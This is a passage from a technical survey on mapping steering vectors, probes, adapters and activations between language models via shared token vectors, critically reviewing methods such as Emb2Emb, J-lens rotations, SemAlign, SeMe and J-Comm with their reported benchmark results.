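The successes suggest that some information about sentiment can be transferred between models through their vocabularies. One likely reason for the failures is that stitching, like the logit lens, applies the output matrix to a middle-layer activation, and this works less well far from the output. Fine-tuning may also encode the sentiment classification in directions that have little effect on token scores.

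### Steering vectors through Emb2Emb

Before building Emb2Emb, Lee and colleagues checked whether models arrange their tokens alike. They computed the cosine similarities among the same 20,000 tokens in each model and correlated these similarities between models of the same family. The correlations were high for most pairs of GPT-2 and Llama 3 models. In the Llama 3 models with untied matrices, however, the output vectors matched well but the input embeddings did not. Correlations among the three sizes of Gemma 2 were low, and Lee and colleagues could not explain why.

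They also compared each token's neighbourhood in the two models by finding the weights, summing to one, that best rebuild its vector from its ten nearest neighbours. For most tokens, the weights were very similar in both models. For some, they weren't similar at all. These may be tokens that hardly occur in the training data, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". Their vectors are probably still close to their random starting values, so they contribute only noise to a map between models.

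Emb2Emb samples 100,000 tokens, fits M, multiplies a steering vector by M, and adds the result to the other model's activations. GPT-2 has only about half that many tokens, so its maps must be fitted on fewer. Lee and colleagues transferred vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the one with 8 billion. They tested the vectors on questions with two possible answers, measuring how far steering moved the model towards the answer that displays the behaviour. In GPT-2, they subtracted a transferred toxicity vector while the model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to bring out toxic text. They report that steering vectors can be transferred in both families.

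All of these transfers were between models in one family, which share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. The method also relies on the arrangement of output vectors persisting into the middle layers, where the steering takes place.

### Probes and steering vectors need different maps

We add a steering vector to an activation $h$, whereas we use a probe $w$ to read an activation by taking the inner product $w^\top h$. Within one model both are lists of $d$ numbers, but we have to map them to another model in different ways.

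Suppose an activation $h_A$ corresponds to $T h_A + b$ in model B. A push δ in A changes its counterpart in B by

$$T(h_A + \delta) + b - (T h_A + b) = T\delta$$

so a steering vector goes through the forward map. A probe should give the same reading in B as in A. If $T'$ is the map from B back to A, then up to a constant

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top T' h_B = (T'^\top w)^\top h_B$$

so a probe goes through the transpose of the reverse map. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, call these rules the steering law and the probe law.

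If stitching is the map between activations, T is $U_B^+U_A$ and T′ is $U_A^+U_B$. The transpose of T′ is the Emb2Emb map. So stitching follows the steering law and Emb2Emb follows the probe law, which makes sense because an output vector is itself a probe for its token. But Emb2Emb applies its map to steering vectors, which is risky. In the toy example, it turns a push towards apple in model A into a push in model B that raises red the most.

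Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the choice of law matters, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps to activations on 12,800 neutral texts rather than to token vectors. They then carried directions for truthfulness and sentiment between the models, in twelve combinations of source, target and concept. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept. The probe also took into account how much activations vary among texts of the same kind. The table gives the share of the target model's own result that a transferred direction kept. (For probes, this is accuracy above chance.)

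| Direction carried | Probe law | Steering law |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 81% to 91% | −10% to 87% |
| Steering vector | −13% to 85% | 44% to 93% |

In all twelve cases, probe vectors worked better when mapped with the probe law, and steering vectors with the steering law. Using the wrong law reduced performance most when Gemma was one of the two models. Gemma's difference vector for truthfulness steers the model, though it hardly separates true from false answers when used as a probe. When mapped to the other two models, it had no useful steering effect under the probe law, but under the steering law it had 62% and 69% of the effect of those models' own vectors.

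Probes may also transfer better than steering vectors, but this is less certain. They kept a larger share of their performance in 11 of 12 cases, but their accuracy is close to the maximum, which makes a slightly worse probe look better than it is. On a scale without this ceiling, they kept a larger share in 9 cases. The maps also fit the texts about truthfulness and sentiment much less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the loss in steering. Finally, the 12 cases aren't independent, because they involve only three models.

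If the map is a rotation, the laws are the same, because a rotation's transpose is its inverse. Sadeghi and Becker tried a rotation for probes, and it did about as well as the probe law in ten cases. It did clearly worse for sentiment probes transferred to Gemma, where it kept 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% for the probe law. They didn't test a rotation for steering.

### Carrying LM-Steer to another model

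The same issue arises when the object to transfer is a matrix. In LM-Steer, the learned matrix W changes the score of token t by $\varepsilon h^\top W u_t$. To reuse it in model B, one fits a map H that takes B's output vectors to A's, so that $H u_t^B \approx u_t^A$. If H also takes B's activations to A's, the change in the score becomes

$$\varepsilon\,(H h_B)^\top W (H u_t^B) = \varepsilon\, h_B^\top (H^\top W H)\, u_t^B$$

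and the matrix for B is $H^\top W H$. It has the right size whatever the widths of the two models. Han and colleagues report that LM-Steer can be transferred between models of different sizes in this way, without any new training.

The formula uses one map for both activations and output vectors. A version that treats them separately would map B's output vector into A's space, apply W there, and map the result back. If the models have equal width and the fit is exact, this gives $H^{-1}WH$, which equals $H^\top W H$ only if H is a rotation. LM-Steer avoids one difficulty that Emb2Emb faces, because it acts only at the output, where the model uses these token vectors.

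### Reusing a vision adapter

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* uses shared tokens to give sight to language models trained only on text. A vision encoder turns an image into patch vectors, and a small adapter network turns these into vectors that the language model reads as if they were input embeddings. An adapter trained for one language model is useless to another, since the two have different embedding spaces. The paper therefore fits a map from one model's input embeddings to the other's, over 95,369 shared tokens:

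$$W e_t^A + c \approx e_t^B$$

The last step of the adapter is itself linear. If it computes $W_2 x + b_2$, applying the map afterwards gives

$$W(W_2 x + b_2) + c = (W W_2)\,x + (W b_2 + c)$$

so one can fold the map into the adapter without adding any parameters. Least squares on the token vectors themselves is the right choice here. Input embeddings enter the residual stream as activations, and so do the adapter's outputs, so both need the same map.

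The adapter was built for a Kimi model, and maps from that model's embeddings to those of four Qwen3 models fit poorly. The squared error was 77–89% of the squared length of the target embeddings, compared with 100% for a map that always returns zero. The average cosine similarity between a mapped embedding and the real one was 0.36–0.50. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that the input embeddings of the untied Llama 3 models had little in common, even though the models belong to one family.

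The map was therefore only a starting point. The adapter was then trained on 131,072 conversations about images, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems shown as pictures. With the finished adapter, GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about images, compared with 42.3% when it received no image. That gain comes mostly from the training and doesn't show that token labels alone can transfer vision from one model to another.

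### How similar J-lens vectors are across models

Stitching and Emb2Emb use output vectors, which fit only the end of the model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* instead compares J-lens vectors, which each model has at every layer. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that models trained on different data, or different kinds of data, converge on a shared representation of the world. The study covers 45 language, vision and combined models. It uses "J-space" to mean the whole set of a model's J-lens vectors, while Anthropic's researchers use the term for sums of a few of them.

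Its first comparison needs no map between models. For 1,456 English words that are single tokens in all the language models, it subtracts the average J-lens vector from each word's vector, then makes a table of the cosine similarities between every pair of words in each model. It compares the models' tables using centred kernel alignment, which is 1 if two tables are proportional and has an expected value of 0 if they are unrelated. The averages below come from 207 pairs of language models from different families.

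| What the similarities are based on | Alignment between families |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors, first layer | 0.50 |
| J-lens vectors, 87% of the way through | 0.78 |
| Plain output vectors | 0.64 |
| J-lens vectors at 87%, with randomised layers | 0.57 |
| J-lens vectors at 87%, with shuffled word labels | 0.002 |

The row with randomised layers is an important control. A layer adds to the residual stream, so even a model with random layers passes its output vectors back almost unchanged, and its J-lens vectors will resemble another model's for that reason alone. Trained layers raise the alignment from 0.57 to 0.78. Texts shared between training sets could also produce similar tables, because the same words occur together in all of them. After the study removed the part that word co-occurrence and GloVe vectors predict, the alignment was still 0.72. (GloVe is an older set of word vectors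 learned from co-occurrence counts.)

Alignment depends on depth, and in the first layer J-lens vectors agree less between models than plain output vectors do. Alignment also grew with model size, but mostly below about one billion parameters, and Gemma 3 stayed at 0.66–0.71 at every size. Alignment is not unique to J-lens vectors, since the models' average activations on the same words had an alignment of 0.76.

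### A rotation between J-spaces

If two models arranged their words identically, a rotation would carry one set of vectors exactly onto the other. The study looked for the rotation that comes closest. Put the centred J-lens vectors of the matched words into the rows of $X_A$ and $X_B$, and decompose

$$X_B^\top X_A = P\,\Sigma\,Q^\top, \qquad R = PQ^\top$$

The matrix on the left plays the same role as C in the earlier maps. The rotation R keeps that matrix's matched directions, P and Q, but discards the singular values in Σ, which would stretch some directions more than others. If the models' widths differ, R preserves lengths and angles only on a subspace whose dimension is at most the smaller width.

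The study fitted R on 6,000 words for 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. It then used R to map the vectors of 300 other words, none sharing a stem with the first 6,000, into the receiving model and steered that model with them. For comparison, it fitted an unconstrained linear map by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries. Halfway through the model, the rotated vector made the target word the most probable token in 95.5% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the linear map and 98.2% for the receiving model's own vector.

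Side effects are a stricter test. The study compared the changes in 2,499 other words with those that the receiver's own vector caused.

| Map | Rank correlation at 53% of the depth | Rank correlation at 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of J-lens vectors | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Unconstrained linear map of J-lens vectors | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Unconstrained linear map of plain output vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

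The study's headline result is that a rotation recovers 92% of the steering of the best linear map. This percentage is the ratio of these correlations (0.72 to 0.78, for example) and doesn't mean that the transferred vector has 92% of the effect.

The row for plain output vectors is relevant to Emb2Emb, which also maps output vectors and uses the result in the middle of the model. In a separate test at 20–33% of the depth, the correlation for such maps fell to 0.44–0.48, while the correlation for maps of J-lens vectors stayed at 0.85–0.86. The loss may be smaller within one model family, where Lee and colleagues worked.

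The probe law poses no problem for these transfers because, although a J-lens vector is a probe in origin, the aim is to reproduce the receiver's own J-lens vector, and a map fitted on such vectors does that. For directions that come from activations, a rotation is safer because it satisfies both laws. The study tested this by rotating seven "persona vectors" for character traits, each a difference between average activations, between four chat models. The rotation was fitted on the models' activations for single words, not on persona vectors. On average, the rotated vectors had 57% of the effect of the receiver's own.

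### Why a rotation comes so close

The normalisation in front of each layer is part of the explanation. Without it, one could replace every activation h with Kh, for any invertible matrix K, and undo the change in the weights applied to it. The model would compute the same function, but the angles between its J-lens vectors would be different, so comparing these angles between models would be meaningless.

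Normalisation rules out most of these changes. The version in Llama 2 divides by the activation's root mean square, so after the change a layer would receive a multiple of

$$\frac{Kh}{\|Kh\|}$$

Fixed weights can undo this only if the length of Kh is the same multiple of the length of h for every activation h. This requires K to be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection and a uniform rescaling. Such a K preserves angles, so the angles between J-lens vectors are a real property of each model.

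This argument applies to one model at a time and doesn't imply that two models have the same angles. An exact rotation between two models exists only if their tables of inner products are proportional, and in practice the tables are only similar. On a scale where 1 means an exact rotation, language models from different families reached 0.77 in late layers, compared with 0.40 for shuffled words. The study conjectures that models learn the same relations among concepts because they learn from the same world, but doesn't test this.

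Most of the unconstrained linear map's advantage over a rotation seems to come from simple rescaling. Evening out the variance along each model's own axes, rotating, and then restoring the receiver's variance raises the correlations to 0.84 and 0.77, almost as high as with the linear map.

### Transfer to models that process images

The study also mapped word vectors from language models into three kinds of models that handle images. Qwen3-VL answers questions about pictures, SDXL generates pictures from text descriptions, and 19 image classifiers sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. For the classifiers, which have never processed text, the study used class names as the matched labels and the rows of the classification layer as the output vectors. The last two rows of the table give the increase in the target's score relative to the other classes or words.

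| Receiving model | Measure | Rotation | Linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL | Draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Image classifiers, from language models | Increase in score | 3.1 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| Language models, from image classifiers | Increase in score | 3.1 | 3.7 | 15.7 |

For Qwen3-VL, the researchers subtracted the rotated vector for "dog" from the one for "elephant" and added the difference to the patches of a dog photo. The model then identified the dog as an elephant. They also put two dog photos side by side and changed only one. In 92% of these tests, the model named the new object only in the changed half. It also answered most questions about the new object's properties, such as whether it has legs or wheels, as it would for a real picture of that object.

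Some of this effect doesn't depend on the picture. The same vectors made the model name the new object in 26% of tests on a plain grey image and in 38% of tests on unrelated photos. Rotated GloVe vectors succeeded in 51% of the ordinary tests, so simple word statistics can account for much, but not all, of the transfer.

The image classifiers are the most interesting case because they rule out text as the source of the similarity. All 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model had a positive effect in both directions. But the effect was only 20–23% as large as that of the receiver's own vector, and about two thirds of the increase was shared with related classes. For example, a vector for one breed of dog mostly raises dogs in general. Rotated activations worked better than rotated J-lens vectors from classifiers to language models, with 44% of the effect of the receiver's own activation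 vector.

In other vision models, J-lens vectors didn't align beyond the controls. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from unlabelled images, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on top of them to obtain J-lens vectors. The resulting word neighbourhoods agreed less with those of language models (0.14) than when the layers underneath were random (0.17). In CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn to match images with captions, most of the agreement came from the text encoder. The researchers conclude that J-lens vectors align only if the model has a trained route from its activations to labelled outputs.

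Results from V-JEPA 2, a video model, suggest that this route need not shape the encoder. Its encoder also learned without labels, but Meta released it with a classifier of four attention layers and a linear layer, trained to recognise 174 actions. V-JEPA 2's J-lens vectors aligned with those of ordinary video classifiers, and after a single rotation, its vectors could steer those classifiers and theirs could steer it.

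## Training and messaging between models through token coordinates

Two models that share a vocabulary can exchange an activation without fitting a map between their activation spaces. One model converts the activation into a list of tokens with a number for each, and the other rebuilds a vector from that list using its own token vectors. The models' widths don't have to match, because the list refers only to tokens. SemAlign uses such lists to train a smaller model on signals from a larger one, SeMe proposes them for merging models, and J-Comm sends them as messages while the models run.

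### Training a smaller model layer by layer

The usual way to make a small model imitate a large one is distillation, which trains the small model to reproduce the large one's next-token probabilities. Other methods move parts of the large model's weights across. LaTen, from Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Incompatibility*, is one of these, but weights that work in one model need not have a compatible function in another. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Neural Incompatibility*, therefore transfer activations. Their method, SemAlign, first posted in October 2025, builds on the dual vectors that they call semantic bases. To train Llama 2 7B (32 layers, width 4,096) on signals from Llama 2 13B (40 layers, width 5,120), it works as follows:

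1. Multiply the activations of each source layer by the gradient of the task's loss, and add up the results to get one importance score per layer. Keep the 32 highest-scoring layers and pair them in order with the 32 target layers.
2. For each token of a training text, score the source activation on all 32,000 of the source's dual vectors.
3. Use these scores as weights on the target's dual vectors, and add up the weighted vectors. The sum is a vector of width 4,096 that serves as the training signal.
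4. Train the first target layer while the others stay fixed, then freeze it and train the second, and so on up to the last.

The training adjusts only a LoRA update in each layer.

In terms of the fitted maps between models, let $C = U_B^\top U_A$, and let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the frame operators of the source and the target. With dual vectors in both steps, the rebuilt vector is

$$\tilde h_B = U_B^+ (U_A^+)^\top h_A = S_B^{-1}\, C\, S_A^{-1} h_A$$

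Stitching ($S_B^{-1}C$) and Emb2Emb ($CS_A^{-1}$) each correct for the overlaps in one model. SemAlign's formula corrects for the overlaps in both models, which is one correction too many if the aim is to keep the token scores. Suppose the source is the toy model with red, round and apple, and the target is the version with the first coordinate doubled. The apple activation has coefficients 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, and combining the target's dual vectors with these coefficients gives (0.2, 0.3). This has the same direction as the stitched vector but half its length. The red activation, however, becomes (0.34, −0.24), which is 35 degrees away from the stitched vector (0.5, 0).

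Gu and colleagues also describe the output matrix and its pseudoinverse as a pair for reading and rebuilding. The paper's formulas use the dual vectors in both steps, but if the code reads with the output matrix itself, the map is exactly stitching, without the extra correction.

### What the training loss compares

The loss doesn't ask the target layer to reproduce the rebuilt vector. Let $x_i$ be the layer's input at token i, $y_i$ its output and $\tilde y_i$ the rebuilt vector. SemAlign compares what the layer adds with what it would have to add to reach the rebuilt vector:

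$$\Delta_i = y_i - x_i, \qquad \Delta^*_i = \tilde y_i - x_i$$

It subtracts the average over the text's tokens from each set and scales every vector to length 1. The inner products between tokens i and j then give two tables of similarities, $K_{ij}$ for the layer and $K^*_{ij}$ for the signal. The loss is the weighted average of their squared differences:

$$L_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} |K^*_{ij}|\,(K_{ij} - K^*_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i \ne j} |K^*_{ij}|}$$

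Token pairs that are strongly similar or strongly opposed in the signal therefore count most. Every stage of training also minimises the KL divergence between the source's and target's next-token probabilities, as in ordinary distillation.

A table of similarities between tokens doesn't depend on the model's coordinates, so one could compute it for what a source layer adds and compare it directly with the target's table, without translation. SemAlign needs the translation only because it subtracts the target's input from the rebuilt vector. This subtraction also makes the loss sensitive to the lengths of the two vectors, and no step in the formulas matches them. If the rebuilt vector is much shorter than the input, $\Delta^*$ is almost $-x$, and the loss mostly trains the layer to preserve the similarities already in its own input.

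The loss has also changed between versions. The July 2026 conference version of *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer loss based on differences in token scores, weighted by Fisher information (a measure of how strongly each score affects the predictions).

### Benchmark results for SemAlign

Gu and colleagues tested the method on exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). They compared it with LaTen and with Seeking, which uses parts of the source's weights to initialise a LoRA update in the target and then fine-tunes it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

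| Benchmark | Target before training (7B) | SemAlign | Seeking | LaTen | Source (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.20 | 50.30 | 49.60 | 44.40 | 52.90 |
| GSM8K | 16.07 | 19.21 | 28.23 | 20.47 | 20.55 |
| HumanEval | 14.05 | 17.34 | 15.44 | 14.63 | 18.75 |
| MBPP | 17.80 | 18.78 | 20.60 | 18.20 | 19.20 |

SemAlign improves the target on all four benchmarks. Gu and colleagues emphasise that its scores are closest to the source's, with an average gap of 1.44 points compared with 3.92 for Seeking and 3.43 for LaTen. But this measure also penalises a model for beating the source, as Seeking's did by 7.68 points on GSM8K. Seeking has the highest average accuracy at 28.5%, compared with 27.9% for the source and 26.4% for SemAlign. Similar scores are also weak evidence of similar behaviour, since two models can get the same number of questions right but differ in which ones.

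With sources fine-tuned for programming, SemAlign did better than both alternatives:

| Source | Benchmark | Source's score | Seeking | LaTen | SemAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B-Python | HumanEval | 47.56 | 16.05 | 14.02 | 20.12 |
| CodeLlama-13B-Python | MBPP | 37.80 | 21.40 | 17.80 | 22.35 |
| WizardCoder-13B-Python | HumanEval | 56.71 | 15.04 | 14.02 | 19.46 |
| WizardCoder-13B-Python | MBPP | 41.60 | 19.80 | 18.60 | 21.18 |

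Even here, it closed only 13–23% of the gap between the target and the source. WizardCoder is the better of the two source models at programming, but its target learned less. Gu and colleagues suggest that such short training can't recreate the extensive fine-tuning behind these models.

All these figures come from single runs, and the paper has no ablations. The most useful ablation would be to train with the distillation term alone, since that term could account for much of the improvement without any dual vectors. Another would be to shuffle the token labels between the two models before rebuilding the activations.

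Gu and colleagues measured how similar the source's and target's layer outputs were before and after training. The similarities were already high before training, and their pattern hardly changed. They conclude that the method is safe, but the result also gives no evidence that training made the layers more alike.

### Does rebuilding an activation keep its direction?

The main evidence for SemAlign's use of dual vectors is a test on one model, Llama 2 7B. Gu and colleagues ran it on HumanEval, split each layer's activations into components along the dual vectors, added up the components, and compared the sum with the original activations. The cosine similarity was high at every layer. They argue that this reflects the meaning of the dual vectors, because with a random collection of vectors the sum would be perpendicular to the original.

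The frame operator predicts otherwise. Let h be an activation of length 1 in d dimensions, and let $r_1, \dots, r_N$ be random unit vectors. Splitting h and adding up the components gives

$$h' = \sum_{i=1}^N (r_i^\top h)\, r_i$$

The inner product of h′ with h is the sum of the squared scores $(r_i^\top h)^2$. Each has an average of 1/d, so the total is about N/d. The squared length of h′ is a sum over all pairs of vectors:

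$$\|h'\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} (r_i^\top h)(r_i^\top r_j)(r_j^\top h) \approx \frac{N}{d} + \frac{N^2}{d^2}$$

The first term comes from the N pairs in which i equals j, and the second from the roughly N² others, which contribute 1/d² each on average. Dividing the inner product by the length gives

$$\cos(h, h') \approx \frac{N/d}{\sqrt{N/d + N^2/d^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + d/N}}$$

| Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions | Predicted cosine |
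|---|---|
| 41 | 0.10 |
| 410 | 0.30 |
| 4,096 | 0.71 |
| 32,000 | 0.94 |

A random vector for each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would therefore also preserve the direction of h almost perfectly. Although any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular, each component leans slightly towards h. These contributions add up, while the parts that point elsewhere mostly cancel. The sum is close to perpendicular to h only with about 41 vectors or fewer. Gu and colleagues don't say how many random vectors they mean, and they report no results for random vectors.

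Their figure compares the dual vectors with vectors from the input side of the model. The input-side vectors gave cosines close to zero. They attribute this to arbitrary vectors tending to be perpendicular, but 32,000 arbitrary vectors would give a cosine of 0.94, so the cause must be something else. The input-side vectors may share a direction. Suppose each had a component of 0.3 along one common direction and was otherwise random. Any two would overlap by only 0.09 on average, yet the common direction would dominate the sum. For an activation aligned with this direction only by chance (a cosine of about 1/64), the predicted cosine falls to about 0.17.

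The test can still show that the dual vectors are spread evenly enough not to distort Llama 2's activations much, which the input-side vectors apparently are not. This matters because a strong distortion within one model would probably carry over to the other. (If the test read with the output matrix and rebuilt with the pseudoinverse, the cosine would be exactly 1 for any activation, and we would learn nothing from it.) But the test doesn't check the token labels, since assigning the 32,000 vectors to different tokens would leave the sum unchanged. The labels matter only when a second model rebuilds the activation, and the test involves only one model.

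### Merging models

Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2025), in *SeMe*, had already proposed a similar exchange in May 2025, five months before SemAlign. Model merging combines the weights of several models into one, for example by averaging them. Simple averaging works best when all the models are fine-tuned versions of the same original, because their coordinates then still correspond. SeMe aims to merge models without that restriction and without any data or training. Its core is a translation of activations between two models that share a vocabulary:

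1. Compute the dual vectors of both models.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of an activation in the first model with each of its dual vectors, and turn these similarities into probabilities.
3. Use the probabilities as weights on the second model's dual vectors and add them up.
4. Correct the length of the result if necessary.

If the second step uses a softmax, as the word "probabilities" suggests, it could lose most of the information. In thousands of dimensions, the cosine similarity with most dual vectors is probably close to zero. Two tokens with similarities of 0.1 and −0.1 would get weights that differ by a factor of only 1.22, so nearly every activation would end up close to the average of all the dual vectors. SemAlign avoids this by using the signed scores directly.

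A larger problem is that the four steps produce an activation, while merging models requires weights, and the paper doesn't explain how to get from one to the other. Without a softmax, the translation is linear, so one could multiply it into the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream, then average the results with the second model's matrices. But the internal units of two separately trained feed-forward modules would still not correspond. For models with different numbers of layers, the paper proposes interpolating between neighbouring layers.

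Gu and colleagues state in the abstract that extensive experiments show SeMe outperforming existing methods, but the paper contains no benchmark results. They leave the length correction to future experiments, and the paper's conclusion describes a different method, which freezes layers during fine-tuning. SeMe is only a proposal for now, and they call the paper an early-stage version.

### A message with two channels

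SemAlign changes the target's weights, so the source is no longer needed once training ends. J-Comm, the 2026 system in which Wang and colleagues introduced GEAR, leaves both models' weights unchanged and passes information between them for each new question. Both models see the question, but the sender acts as a planner and the receiver has to solve the problem. The sender reasons in mixtures of token embeddings for 40 to 32,768 steps and never writes an answer. It then sends the receiver two kinds of information about its last 400 steps.

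The first channel, called H, contains the mixture weights of at most ten tokens at each step. The receiver uses these weights to average its own input embeddings of the tokens, then scales the result to the typical length of its embeddings. It reads the resulting 400 vectors as if they were part of its prompt.

The J channel describes what the sender computed from each mixture. Wang and colleagues take the sender's activation at block 26, a layer in the later part of the model, scale it to length 1, and score it on the J-lens vectors of the tokens, also scaled to length 1. The message consists of the 32 tokens with the highest scores, together with those scores. The receiver looks up its own J-lens vectors for the same tokens and puts them into the rows of a matrix B. With the scores in a list c, it then looks for a vector d that would get the same scores:

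$$d = \arg\min_d\ \|Bd - c\|^2 + \lambda\|d\|^2 = B^\top(BB^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}c$$

A small penalty (λ = 0.001) keeps d from becoming very long. The receiver scales d in proportion to the length of its own activation and adds the result at the position of the matching H vector. It does this only while reading the message, then writes its answer normally.

The inverse in the formula corrects for overlaps between the chosen tokens. In the toy model, the activation (1, 0) scores 1 on red and 0.8 on apple. If a receiver with the same token vectors used these two scores directly as weights, the weighted sum of the vectors would tilt towards apple. With the inverse and no penalty, the receiver recovers the activation exactly, because (1, 0) is the only vector with those two scores.

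But two models never have exactly the same overlaps, so the correction can overcorrect. Suppose the receiver's vector for apple is (0.94, 0.35), which is closer to red than the sender's is. To give scores of 1 and 0.8, the receiver's reconstructed vector must be about (1, −0.39), which includes a negative amount of round that was not in the sender's vector. The closer two chosen token vectors are, the more the correction magnifies such differences between the models, and the penalty limits this only when the two vectors are almost identical. Near-duplicates are likely among the chosen tokens because J-Comm picks the 32 highest-scoring tokens rather than using a sparse decomposition. In one example from a medical question, the chosen tokens included both "apoptosis" (a form of cell death) and the fragment "apopt".

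The J-lens vectors also predict the effect of d only on average. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two variables whose Jacobian, averaged over two points, is the identity. The average Jacobian predicts that a push of (0.2, 0.1) will change the output by (0.2, 0.1), but at one of the points the change is (−0.68, 0.1). A push can therefore have the opposite of its predicted effect in a particular context.

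### What each channel adds

Wang and colleagues tested messages from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B on seven benchmarks. In the text condition, the sender writes a plan and the receiver reads it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | No message | Text | H only | H and J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.58 | 93.25 | 92.12 | 94.54 |
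| MATH500 (mathematics) | 88.20 | 93.20 | 93.60 | 94.80 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 39.90 | 45.96 | 49.49 | 54.55 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 69.76 | 78.55 | 78.40 | 80.52 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 72.22 | 71.16 | 73.54 | 76.72 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 67.78 | 68.33 | 72.78 | 73.33 |
| ALFWorld (tasks in a simulated household) | 49.25 | 61.39 | 59.70 | 62.93 |

The H channel accounts for most of the gain over no message on every benchmark except MBPP+. On AIME, J adds almost nothing. Over three runs of the 60 questions, the receiver got 132 of 180 answers right with both channels, 131 with H alone, 123 in the text condition and 122 on its own. The score with both channels had a standard deviation of 1.67 percentage points across runs, three times the apparent effect of J.

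The larger benchmarks provide better evidence for J. It added about 32 correct answers per run on GSM8K and 27 on MedQA, which have over 1,200 questions each. The gain of 5.06 points on GPQA-Diamond amounts to only ten questions. It's also about as large as an unexplained drop in J-Comm's score on that benchmark, from 54.55% with Qwen3-4B as the receiver to 49.49% with the larger Qwen3-8B.

Wang and colleagues also tested J with a sender that reasoned for the same number of steps using an earlier rule from the LatentMAS system. Adding J to H then improved five of the seven results, left MATH500 unchanged and lowered MedQA by 1.10 points. AIME improved by 6.11 points, compared with 0.55 when the sender used GEAR. Across both sets of results, J helped in 12 of 14 comparisons, so a small real effect is plausible, but its size seems to depend heavily on the setting.

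The AIME score depends on the depth and length of the message. Adding the J vectors at block 20 gave the same score as leaving them out, and adding them at block 29 lowered it to 71.67%. Sending 40 steps instead of 400 gave 70.56%, and sending 500 gave 72.78%. The main result, 73.33%, is the best of several settings tested on the same AIME questions, so it is probably slightly too high.

The comparison with text favours J-Comm because the latent sender could reason for much longer. It could take up to 32,768 steps on either AIME or GSM8K, while the text sender could write at most 8,192 tokens on AIME and 1,024 on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues report that J-Comm generates 19–75% less text than the text condition, but this excludes the sender's latent steps, each of which requires a pass through the model just as a written token does. They acknowledge that these steps remain a large part of the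 total computation.

The H channel may also be close to ordinary text, because in other models most such mixtures give nearly all their weight to one token. If the same is true here, the 400 vectors amount to roughly the last 400 tokens of the sender's reasoning. By that point the sender has often found its answer, so the message may contain it even though the prompt tells the planner not to give one. Sending the top token from each of these steps as text would be a better baseline than a separately written plan, since it would show how much the mixtures contribute.

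Other methods of latent communication can do better than J-Comm on some tasks. StateBridge, which maps activations from a written plan into the receiver's input embeddings, scored higher on GPQA-Diamond when both agents were the same model (45.45% to 41.92% with two copies of Qwen3-4B, and 52.50% to 49.49% with two of Qwen3-8B). J-Comm scored higher on MATH500 and AIME.

### Shuffled messages and different vocabularies

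Adding a vector at 400 positions might change how the receiver answers, whatever the vector represents. To check this, Wang and colleagues kept the H channel but took the J channel from a different question, added at the same relative strength. They report scores for this control only in an experiment with a receiver from another model family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Qwen and Llama have different vocabularies. If a token has the same spelling in both, the receiver uses its own embedding for it. Otherwise, Llama's tokenizer splits the token into pieces, and the receiver averages their embeddings, which loses the order of the pieces. The J channel uses only the 109,566 tokens that Wang and colleagues could match. The sender passed 40 steps to the receiver, which answered the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond.

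| Message | Correct answers, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Text | 73 |
| H only | 71 |
| H and J | 75 |
| H, with J from another question | 69 |

The scores fall in the order we would expect if the content of the J channel matters, since the right message helps slightly and the wrong one hurts slightly. But the differences are four and two questions, and Wang and colleagues give no measure of uncertainty for them. The exchange clearly works across vocabularies, since H alone raises the score from 40 to 71. Wang and colleagues also describe a control that sends J without any information in the H channel, which would show the effect of J alone, but they report no result for it.

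Two worked examples show the tokens in the J channel. The medical question asks which protein a chromosome abnormality affects. The mechanism involves apoptosis, a word that isn't in the question or the answer options. "Apoptosis" was on the list at 68 of the 400 positions, compared with 2 in the shuffled message. The receiver answered correctly and explained this mechanism in all three conditions, including with H alone, so it didn't need the J channel to do so.

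The other question asks how many ways eight people can sit around a square table, counting rotations as the same arrangement. The J channel included "permutations", "factorial" and "rotations". With it, the receiver finished with the correct answer, 8!/4 = 10,080, after 6,018 tokens. With H alone or the shuffled message, it was still comparing 8!/4 with 7! when it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. A useful J channel should help in this way, but this is only one question, and the receiver samples its words at random, so another run might have ended differently.

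## What the token vectors leave out

The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of an activation's variance. Much of the rest may be unimportant, but researchers have found several kinds of content that affect a model's behavior but appear poorly or not at all in a token list.

### Directions that hardly move any score

The output matrix responds much more strongly to some directions than to others. Its singular value decomposition, in the same notation as for the weight matrices, makes this explicit:

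$$Uh = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i\,(r_i^\top h)\,w_i$$

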